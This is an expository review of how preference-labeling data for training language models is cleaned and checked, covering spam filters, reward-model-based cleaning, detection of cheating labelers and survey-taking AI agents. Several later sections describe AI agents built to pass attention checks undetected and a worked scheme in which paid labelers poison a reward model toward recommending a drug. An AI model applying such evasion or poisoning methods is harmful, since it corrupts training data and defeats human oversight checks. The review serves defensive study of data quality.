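A spammer who always answers "no" agrees with a genuine labeler 60% of the time. A filter based on agreement would first remove the people who often answer "yes". Fleisig and colleagues give this explanation for the failures of both CrowdTruth and kappa. It is less convincing for kappa, because kappa corrects for chance and gives a score of zero to anyone who always gives the same answer.

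In preference comparisons, the closest equivalent is a labeler who always picks the longer output.

Fleisig and colleagues have doubts about the spam lists because the datasets' creators had to infer who was spamming from manual checks, attention checks, records such as timing, and the answers people gave. Some "spammers" who looked like genuine labelers may therefore have been genuine. If the creators treated repeated answers as a sign of spam, that may also partly explain why the most recognisable spammers repeated themselves. The lists contain only 59 people in total, and neither dataset consists of preference comparisons.

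The study tested only methods that compare labelers with one another, so it also doesn't show that benchmark tasks have the same faults. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using unambiguous test questions and information such as how long people took. Test questions would easily catch fixed spammers, who always give the same answer, if the expected answers varied. For example, someone who always answers "no" when asked whether a conversation is harmful would fail a test that included a few plainly harmful ones.

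Some projects remove far more than 5%. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) describes a dataset of opinions about computer-generated pictures of people wearing clothes. Each labeler received 50 tasks, including five with unambiguous answers, and the researchers removed anyone who failed those five. They also removed people who gave the same answer more than 80% of the time or disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time. Together, these rules cut the number of answers by 58%, from 1,149,144 to 480,412.

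The rule about repeated answers targets the kind of spammer that Fleisig and colleagues found easiest to recognise. The rule about disagreement is fairly lenient, because someone choosing randomly among three answers disagrees with the majority about two-thirds of the time. But the paper gives only the combined loss, so readers can't tell whether people mostly failed the clear questions or mostly disagreed with others. The researchers also discarded questionnaires with too little agreement, which they report raised average agreement from 0.286 to 0.550. Discarding low-agreement questionnaires always raises the average, so the increase doesn't prove that the remaining work is better.

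### Eight reward models check the labels

Most preference datasets have no list of spammers, and many have only one label per comparison, so researchers who want to clean them often use AI models as judges. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* with Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. They took eight reward models that had done well on a public benchmark and counted how many preferred the same response as the human labeler. None did for 7% of the comparisons, and only one to three did for another 19%. Yeh and colleagues took this as a sign that over a quarter of the dataset was unreliable.

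At least five of the eight models had Anthropic-HH in their training data. They had partly learned what was typical of its labels, so a label they rejected could have been wrong or merely unusual.

Yeh and colleagues had three reviewers re-examine 160 of the comparisons and explain their choices. The reviewers could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers identified six causes of unreliable labels from the reviewers' notes. The table shows how common each cause was in three groups of problem cases. The first group contains only comparisons where at least two of the three reviewers also rejected the original label.

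| Cause | No reward model agreed with the label | Both responses were bad | The three people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original labeler made a mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The request was a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People used different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People set different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses were harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses were false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

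Some labels were obvious mistakes. When a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, the labeler chose a response that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys. Other labels were a matter of taste, such as the choice between two responses to a user who wanted more ideas for a trip to San Diego, one suggesting Legoland and the zoo and the other suggesting shopping and craft beer. People who noticed the same faults also disagreed about how serious they were.

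Differences in taste, criteria or thresholds explained 94% of the cases where the three people disagreed. They explained 18% of cases even in the first group, where all eight models and most of the new labelers rejected the original choice. But that group is small, because the researchers drew only 40 comparisons from the part of the dataset where no model agreed with the label.

To clean their data, Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that no model agreed with, kept most of the disputed comparisons because the disagreement might reflect taste, and removed the low-agreement comparisons about harmlessness, where both responses were often bad. Their figures imply that the removed comparisons made up about 8% of the dataset. This method preserves more dissent than deleting every disputed label would. But when it reverses a label that wasn't a mistake, a model trained on the data learns the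 opposite of what that labeler wanted, which is worse than losing the label.

Models trained on the cleaned data seemed better. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged their responses at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data for 77 of 100 requests. Accuracy at predicting the recorded preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model had its own test set, and a cleaned test set is easier. For example, a model might get 72% of the original test right, including 20% of the comparisons whose labels no reward model agreed with and half of those that the cleaning removes. Cleaning the test in the same way would raise that model's score to 79% without further training.

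Yeh and colleagues also had a separate reward model score the trained models' responses. The average score was 5.30 with the original data and 7.32 with their method. It rose slightly further, to 7.40, when they reversed every label that fewer than half of the eight models agreed with. That crude rule overwrote a quarter of the human choices, including many that differed only in taste. The highest average may therefore mean only that the scoring model had similar preferences to the other eight.

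### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) introduced PrefCleanBench, a comparison of 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, some labeled by humans and others by AI models. In the main experiment, they trained the language model Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

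The methods fall into three families. The first uses GPT-4o to score both responses and discards the human label if the response the labeler rejected scores higher. The second uses reward models, either public ones that vote on each label or new ones trained on the dataset itself. With the new ones, the comparisons that fit the models worst count as errors, so "clean" means typical of the dataset. The third uses rules of thumb, such as keeping the most complex requests. The table shows the average score of the trained model's responses, as measured by a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

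| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex requests | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Yeh and Li used a committee of public reward models that had not been contaminated, which avoids a weakness of the 2024 study. Removing the labels that most of these models rejected gave the highest average on all four datasets. Reversing those labels was worse than leaving them unchanged on three of the datasets. If the rejected labels had mostly been simple mistakes, reversing them should have helped.

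Yeh and Li examined 50 rejected comparisons from HelpSteer2. Many had poor requests, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or an instruction to list product descriptions without any information about the products. The responses were generic or made up, and some of the labels were correct. The filter may therefore have helped largely because it removed poor requests.

The last row of the table supports this explanation. That method chooses requests by complexity and ignores which response people preferred, yet it improved the average on three datasets, though only barely on HelpSteer2. With GPT-4o as the judge, it did better than any other method on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on another collection of preference data, models generally did better when the researchers filtered by quality and type of task than when they only removed labels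 that conflicted with a reward model's scores. A company that discards poor requests can get some of the benefits of cleaning its data without excluding anyone's taste.

The benchmark's other measure exaggerates the improvements. Yeh and Li report how often GPT-4o rated a response from the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as one from the model trained on the original data. Because ties count as successes, two equally good models can both score well above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored at least 58% on this measure, but only three improved the average reward.

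Shared taste between the filter and the judge doesn't fully explain the results. When GPT-4o both chose which Anthropic-HH labels to remove and judged the results, the model trained on the cleaned data won or tied only 49% of the time. Yeh and Li also compared GPT-4o's judgments with human judgments on 50 cases and found high agreement. This makes GPT-4o a more credible judge of ordinary quality, but it doesn't show what the labelers whose comparisons were removed would think of the new model.

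Yeh and Li suggest that removing 20–30% of comparisons is usually best, far more than the 5% of labelers that Fleisig and colleagues recommend. Yeh and Li wanted higher-scoring models, while Fleisig and colleagues wanted to preserve the range of opinion. The evidence for 20–30% is uneven. When Yeh and Li removed the comparisons that were the worst fit for reward models trained on UltraFeedback, the average reward was lower at 10% removal than with no cleaning, and it fell further with each increase up to 40%.

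Their definition of the task assumes that one response in a pair is truly preferable, so a sincere minority preference counts as an error. They acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for preference data, so they can't measure how many good labels each method removes. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) kept only examples that several automated evaluators agreed on. It reports gains for general instructions but mixed results with a Llama model, and it rejects the broader claim that less data is always better.

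### Inferring care from ordinary users' choices

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from their users by occasionally showing two responses and asking which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that the usual checks don't work in this setting. Users write their own requests, so the company can't hide benchmark tasks among them or make people repeat a comparison.

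Their solution is to generate the two responses with models of different strength. Suppose people in general prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$. Cai and Li use the same coin-flip model as the research on bonuses. A user is attentive on a share $\eta$ of comparisons and guesses on the rest. If $\mu$ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model's response 62% of the time, halfway between 50% and 74%, the estimate of $\eta$ is 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the content of requests or responses. Software estimates $\eta$ for every user, and the company can then discard the choices of those who seem least attentive.

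Like MACE, this method can score honest disagreement as random clicking. Suppose a user reads everything but likes short, plain answers, and the weaker model writes those more often. That user might prefer each model half the time and get an $\eta$ of zero. The method can also lower a user's score because of the topics they ask about. If the stronger model wins 74% of comparisons overall but only 55% of those about poetry, an attentive user who asks only about poetry gets an $\eta$ of about 0.2. Cai and Li recognise the second problem and suggest grouping requests by topic.

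A fully attentive user can also appear careless by chance. With 50 comparisons per user and a $\mu$ of 0.74, the standard error of such a user's estimated $\eta$ is about 0.26, so they could seem careless on half of the comparisons. With a much weaker second model and a $\mu$ of 0.98, the error falls to about 0.04. But almost everyone then prefers the same model, and Cai and Li note that very uneven pairs can make training less effective.

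The tests used 400 simulated users. In the simplest case, 80% of them were almost always attentive, and the rest usually clicked at random. Keeping the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version from 63% to 67%. In three other tests, the gains ranged from one to six points. When both responses came from the same model, filtering made no difference, as the coin-flip model predicts.

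In the simulation, attentive users always chose the response that a single reward model scored higher. The simulation had no dissenting users, so it couldn't wrongly exclude any. It shows that the method can find users who choose at random when all the other users have the same preferences.

### Keeping the preferences that filters remove

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual filter. To build reward models that reflected preferences in particular countries, the study deleted comparisons on which a general-purpose reward model already agreed with local people and kept those on which the two disagreed. It used PRISM ratings from Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa.

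The general starting model correctly predicted 58.6% of people's choices, averaged over the seven countries. A company that cleaned the data by discarding the choices this model failed to predict would have thrown out about 41% of them.

Oh and colleagues then compared models trained on all of a country's comparisons with models trained only on the disagreements. They used two test sets, one with all kinds of comparisons and one with only the country's distinctive preferences.

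| Training data | Accuracy on all test comparisons | Accuracy on distinctive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only those the general model disagreed with | 46.9% | 63.0% |

The same filter looks harmful on a test where ordinary preferences outnumber distinctive ones, but very effective on the other test. Most studies of filtering use only the first kind of test.

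The 63% is only a partial success. If the distinctive preferences are the 41% of comparisons that the general model got wrong, the filtered models were right on only about 35% of the remaining comparisons. That is worse than guessing, and suggests that they had partly learned to reverse the general model's choices rather than learned the country's preferences. Oh and colleagues warn that a very high score on distinctive preferences may indicate bias.

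Oh and colleagues got a better balance by giving less weight to a choice the more strongly the general model disagreed with it. In the simplest version, a choice the general model gave a 10% probability counts for about a ninth as much as one it considered a toss-up. When tuned and combined with the filter, this weighting raised accuracy on all comparisons to 63.4%, but accuracy on distinctive preferences was only 28.7%. They reason that strong disagreement is more likely to be a labeling error. That is sensible if errors are common, but the method also gives the least weight to the preferences that most clearly set a country apart.

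Majority answers can also hide preferences even when no labelers are removed. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to questions about local life, with three people per question each rating three responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of the 107 questions, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded a response that most people accepted. One of the paper's illustrations is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could reasonably be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

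The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had approved responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study does show that a forced choice hides how often people find several answers acceptable. A cleaning method that treats every losing response as worse will hide this too.

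Anyone who wants to keep minority preferences still has to separate them from noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated the same model's identical response to the same request at least 15 points apart on different occasions, with a largest gap of 90 points. These cases show that a rating can be unusual without reflecting a stable preference. They don't show how common such inconsistency is, because the researchers searched specifically for large differences.

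*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a way to check whether the answers to a labeling task are consistent with one shared truth or with several stable individual ones. A company could run this check before choosing a filter. If the answers vary by person in a consistent way, the company could ask the same labelers again about the comparisons a reward model rejects, and keep the choices they repeat.

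## Labelers who set out to pass the checks

Some labelers learn how a company checks their work and do just enough to pass, rather than simply guessing or clicking the same option every time. How many people cheat depends heavily on the task. Some of the clearest early figures come from simple judgements about web pages.

### Cheating in paid crowd work

In *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?*, Eickhoff and de Vries (2011) compared two jobs they had posted on Amazon Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower in 2010. In one, people said whether a web page was relevant to a search query. In the other, they judged whether a page suited children of different ages and answered a short survey about guiding children's web searches. The researchers then manually reviewed five people's answers to each of 200 tasks of each kind and decided who had cheated.

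They looked at four signs. The first two were agreement with stored answers and the time people took. The third was agreement with other workers, which showed when a task was so hard that honest people also failed it. The fourth was a trick question about whether the page was in a language other than English, which anyone who had looked at the page could answer.

By these signs, 38% of the people judging relevance were malicious, compared with 2% of those judging suitability for children. When the researchers added benchmark tasks, the shares fell to 29% and 1.5%, so the tasks removed only about a quarter of the cheating. One reason may be that most pages are irrelevant to most queries, so somebody who calls everything irrelevant will usually match the stored answer, much like the labelers who picked the longest text in 2019.

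Some of the people counted as malicious may have been under-qualified or dissenting, because answers that didn't match the stored ones counted against them. But that can hardly explain why one job attracted 19 times as many of them as the other. Eickhoff and de Vries concluded that people who want quick money avoid unfamiliar work that takes thought. Preference comparisons usually take thought, but labelers answer each one with a single click and repeat this many times, so the work is tempting to such people in the same way as the relevance task.

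Changing the layout of the relevance task reduced the share of malicious workers from 29% when people judged one page against ten queries to about 20% when they judged ten pages against one query, and about 17% when every pair was new. Admitting only people from developed countries cut the share to about 5%, but a batch that had taken several hours now took almost a week. About five in six workers were honest before this restriction, so a rule that excludes most of the workforce excludes mainly honest people. For preference data, it also removes whatever tastes are more common in the excluded countries.

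Raising the required approval rating from 95% to 99% made hardly any difference. Many employers approve all the work they receive and discard the bad answers later, so a cheater's rating goes up anyway.

Buchholz and Latorre (2011), in *Crowdsourcing preference tests, and how to detect cheating*, ran 127 crowdsourced tests in which people compared synthetic speech. The task is close to preference labeling because a listener can reasonably prefer either voice. At least one type of cheating became more common over time when nobody stopped it. Cheaters may have learned what they could get away with, or the tests may have attracted more of them. Either way, a low rate of cheating in a pilot study doesn't reliably predict the rate months later.

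Buchholz and Latorre developed measures for excluding cheaters and report that these improved the test results. This is encouraging, but improvement is hard to judge when there are no right answers. Excluding honest people who prefer the less popular voice would also make the difference between two voices look clearer.

### Why a reused set of benchmark tasks wears out

Labelers can help each other identify the checks. In one survey, Eickhoff and de Vries received several submissions from the same account with contradictory ages and marital statuses, and suspected that offices full of people were sharing one login. People who work side by side would soon notice if they kept getting the same questions.

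If each labeler gets 20 benchmark tasks drawn at random from a stock of 200, ten labelers who pool what they have learned will together have seen about 65% of the stock. Someone who knows the answers to those tasks and guesses the rest will match the stored answer 83% of the time and reach a pass mark of 16 out of 20 about 74% of the time, compared with 0.6% for someone who guesses on every task. If the stock contains 2,000 tasks, the ten labelers will have seen less than 10% of it, and the chance of passing with their pooled answers is 1.8%.

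This calculation assumes that labelers find out the stored answers, as they do when a company shows them their mistakes. Secret tests stay useful for longer, but labelers can recognize them too if they are repeated. If most real comparisons go to only one labeler each, a comparison that several labelers remember is probably a test. A company can make tests harder to recognize by sending some real comparisons to several labelers, which also lets it measure agreement. It should also record who has seen which task, so that nobody gets the same test twice unless the company is checking their consistency.

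A large stock of benchmark tasks still becomes outdated if the model keeps changing, as it did during OpenAI's 2019 project. Drawing new tasks from the latest outputs solves this, but someone trustworthy has to check the answers first, even if a reward model selects the candidates.

A recent experiment suggests that cheaters are much harder to catch when they know the tests. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests to tell people from AI agents, which are language models that can operate a web browser by themselves. They then challenged outside experts to build agents that could complete a survey undetected. Six agents whose designers knew nothing about the tests were caught every time. A seventh designer, who had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent whose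 final version was never caught.

One successful agent is a small sample, and its designer did not attempt one of the tests because that would have broken a web service's terms. The agent also took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in about eight, and it cost $6.23 to run when participants earned $1. But a labeler on a specialist project might earn, say, $40 an hour, or $15 in 22.5 minutes, and could still make a profit. The researchers advise varying the tests and continuing to develop new ones.

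### Language models doing the labeler's work

A labeler doesn't need a purpose-built agent to avoid reading two long outputs. They can ask an ordinary chatbot which one is better.

Most measurements of this kind of cheating come from writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise text. They used keystroke data and software that recognises machine-written summaries to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at around 30% on a similar task when workers had no instructions about using models. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

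*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. That doesn't prove they all cheated, but one answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Rilla and colleagues note that some people use language models innocently, for example to translate instructions. A ban on all language model use could exclude a sincere labeler who judges the outputs well but reads the instructions in a second language.

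Researchers often rely on the writing itself to spot machine-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed it. The table shows the signs that the 44 researchers mentioned most often.

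| Sign | Researchers who mentioned it | Available when a labeler only clicks? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style typical of AI | 64% | No |
| Unusually fast completion | 64% | Yes |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 43% | No |
| Very similar answers from different people | 32% | Only as agreement |
| Formatting marks left in the text | 32% | No |

In a preference comparison, speed is the main remaining sign that a labeler set out to pass the checks, but it is weak evidence. Ba and colleagues treat time as only a supporting clue, because some people do good work quickly. Similar answers don't help identify these labelers, since most screening methods reward agreement.

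Nearly 39% of the researchers in the survey rejected submissions from people they suspected, the same share blocked workers, and about 30% took no action against anyone. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that punishing people on unreliable evidence raises ethical problems and loses valid data.

Seeing a model's answer first can sway even labelers who read everything. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labeled subjective material, some of them with a model's suggestions on the screen. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels shifted strongly towards the model's. A labeler who consults a chatbot only to check their own judgement could therefore shift towards its answer without meaning to cheat.

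### Why a chatbot passes more easily than a dissenter

A language model that has learned from many people's preferences tends to choose what most people would choose. If a company's stored answers also come from a consensus, the model's choices will usually match them.

The earlier 20-task test had 1,000 applicants: 750 with majority tastes, 150 dissenting labelers and 100 who guessed. Suppose those 100 instead copy a chatbot that matches the stored answer 95% of the time.

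| Pass mark | Majority-taste labelers who pass | Dissenting labelers who pass | Chatbot users who pass | Chatbot users' share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 622 | 18 | 100 | 13% |
| 18 of 20 | 304 | 2 | 92 | 23% |

Chatbot users make up 10% of the applicants, and stricter screening more than doubles their share of those who pass. Clearer benchmark tasks would let the honest labelers pass again, but they wouldn't reveal the chatbot users, because the model can also do those tasks easily.

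Methods that score labelers by their agreement with one another have the same weakness. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a correction for tasks where people only choose an answer, and say the problem is especially worrying in preference labeling. The company asks a language model to do the same comparisons, then groups the comparisons by the model's answer. Within each group, it applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule, which subtracts labelers' agreement on different comparisons from their agreement on the same one.

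For example, suppose the model chooses A and B equally often. On half of the comparisons, 90% of honest labelers agree with the model, and on the other half, honest labelers split evenly. If their answers are otherwise independent, the average scores are as follows.

| Pair of labelers | Score without sorting | Score after sorting by the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest labelers | 0.16 | 0.08 |
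| An honest labeler and one who copies the model | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two who copy the model | 0.50 | 0 |

Without sorting, labelers earn more by copying the model than by working honestly. After sorting, the model's answer is the same throughout each group, so people who copy it earn nothing, just like people who always click A. Honest labelers still score above zero because they agree most on the comparisons where one output is clearly better, and the model's answer alone doesn't show which comparisons those are.

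The method works only if the company's model gives much the same answers as the one the labelers use. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this with five kinds of language model and two sets of subjective labels. When both sets of model answers came from the same model, people's answers had more information in common than the model's did, which the method requires to catch simple copying. But separate answers from one model remained somewhat correlated after the correction. The researchers conclude that the method can catch people who copy some or all of their answers, but that catching people who read the task and then choose when to cheat may require many checks against known answers. Their tests used simulated cheaters.

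Sorting doesn't help dissenting labelers. In the example, suppose a labeler sincerely disagrees with the majority and agrees with the model on only 10% of the clear comparisons. When paired with a typical honest labeler, this person would average −0.08, which is below the score for copying a chatbot. The method gives good evidence of copying only if a company looks for scores near zero and investigates before removing anyone.

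### Automated respondents and the companies' replies

An AI agent can also complete the whole task, including reading the page and clicking. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that answers surveys in the character of an invented person. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. When a question asked people to give one answer and language models another, the agent always gave the human answer.

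The result shows that passing an attention check is no longer good evidence that a person is present. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed these checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding, rather than somebody who adapts to them. Westwood's experiment doesn't show how many agents are taking surveys or how long an agent could keep an account with a company that watches for them.

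Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Reply to Westwood*. They distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after somebody gives it the link, and an agent that goes undetected on a platform for months. Westwood demonstrated only the second. Companies such as Prolific also check identities and devices and compare a person's behavior across many studies. They also complain that nobody can check Westwood's main claims because he withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply.

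Prolific then funded its own study, which Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes. Its detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, the tool had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. The low rate at the 12 companies confirms that the tool rarely flags honest people, but doesn't show how often it misses AI agents unlike those in the trial. Westwood, who had declined to take part, pointed to Prolific's financial interest and objected that outsiders can't test the tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, who may be more honest than average.

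Zhang, Walatka and colleagues provide a more independent estimate. They first gave 12 possible tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that people rarely failed but ordinary agents often did. The tests checked things like typing patterns and responses to instructions that people can't see. The researchers then counted how many online participants failed at least one.

| Source of participants | Failed at least one test |
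|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The rate on Prolific did not differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person. Some online participants who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up an answer, so the failures are not an exact count of agents. Still, both studies found a serious problem on Mechanical Turk and a much smaller one on Prolific.

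Testing the checks on real people first was a good precaution, because more than 16% of the people tested in person failed some of the rejected checks. A company that had used those checks online without this comparison could have dismissed about one honest person in six as a machine. Even the better checks may be unfair to particular groups, such as blind people, whose screen-reading software could read out an instruction that is invisible on the screen.

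The five tests also worked less well when a person helped the agent. They detected every fully automatic agent the researchers built from an extended version of Westwood's instructions, but only about two-thirds of the runs in which a person helped one commercial agent. The researchers suspect a flaw in their survey design lowered that figure. They also warn that their tests may miss people who use a language model to improve their own answers.

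Verasight's *solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* lists the company's defences, including a verified US phone number, a match with public records, and a requirement that people take surveys from where they registered. These checks make it hard for one person to run 50 accounts, but they don't stop a real person with a verified account from asking a chatbot for every answer, which is a serious gap for labeling companies. The location rule could also wrongly exclude somebody who travels or has moved.

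### Lying only on chosen topics

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) write in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that most people who use AI agents to take surveys just want to earn a few dollars. Their answers can still bias the results. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average dropped to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

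Westwood found that simple instructions could make his agent shift the outcome of a poll. Someone could similarly falsify preference labels to make a model recommend a certain product, and a benchmark gate offers little protection against this. On the earlier test of 20 clear tasks with a pass mark of 16, a careful labeler who lies only about one drug passes 99.7% of the time if no task mentions the drug, and about 99% of the time if one task does and the labeler gets it wrong.

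The damage such labelers can do depends on who judges the comparisons about that drug. Suppose 1,000 labelers judge 100 comparisons each, and 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons are about whether to recommend the drug. Honest labelers choose the recommendation 40% of the time, but a manufacturer has paid 20 labelers to choose it every time.

If software assigns the comparisons at random, the paid labelers judge about 20 of the 1,000, and the share in favor of the drug rises only from 40% to 41%. But if labelers can choose their topics, the 20 paid labelers could judge half of the comparisons about the drug. That would raise the share to 70% and the reward gap from about −0.4 to 0.85, so the reward model would learn to prefer the recommendation. Paid choices about the drug would make up only 0.5% of the labels in the dataset. A real reward model also learns from comparisons on related topics,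 which could make the effect smaller or larger.

Agreement rates would barely reveal the scheme. If each paid labeler judges 25 comparisons about the drug and 75 about other topics, their average agreement with honest labelers falls by about three percentage points, which is well within the normal differences between people. Removing the labelers who agree least with others would mostly remove honest ones.

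Looking at each topic separately is more useful. A company can check whether a few accounts supplied most of the labels about one product, and compare those labels with those from a newly recruited group. It can also limit how many comparisons about a product each person sees. Random assignment gives the best protection on general topics, but it is less practical for medical questions, where the company may want only doctors to judge the answers. A small pool of specialists makes it easier for a few people to supply half of the labels on a subject.
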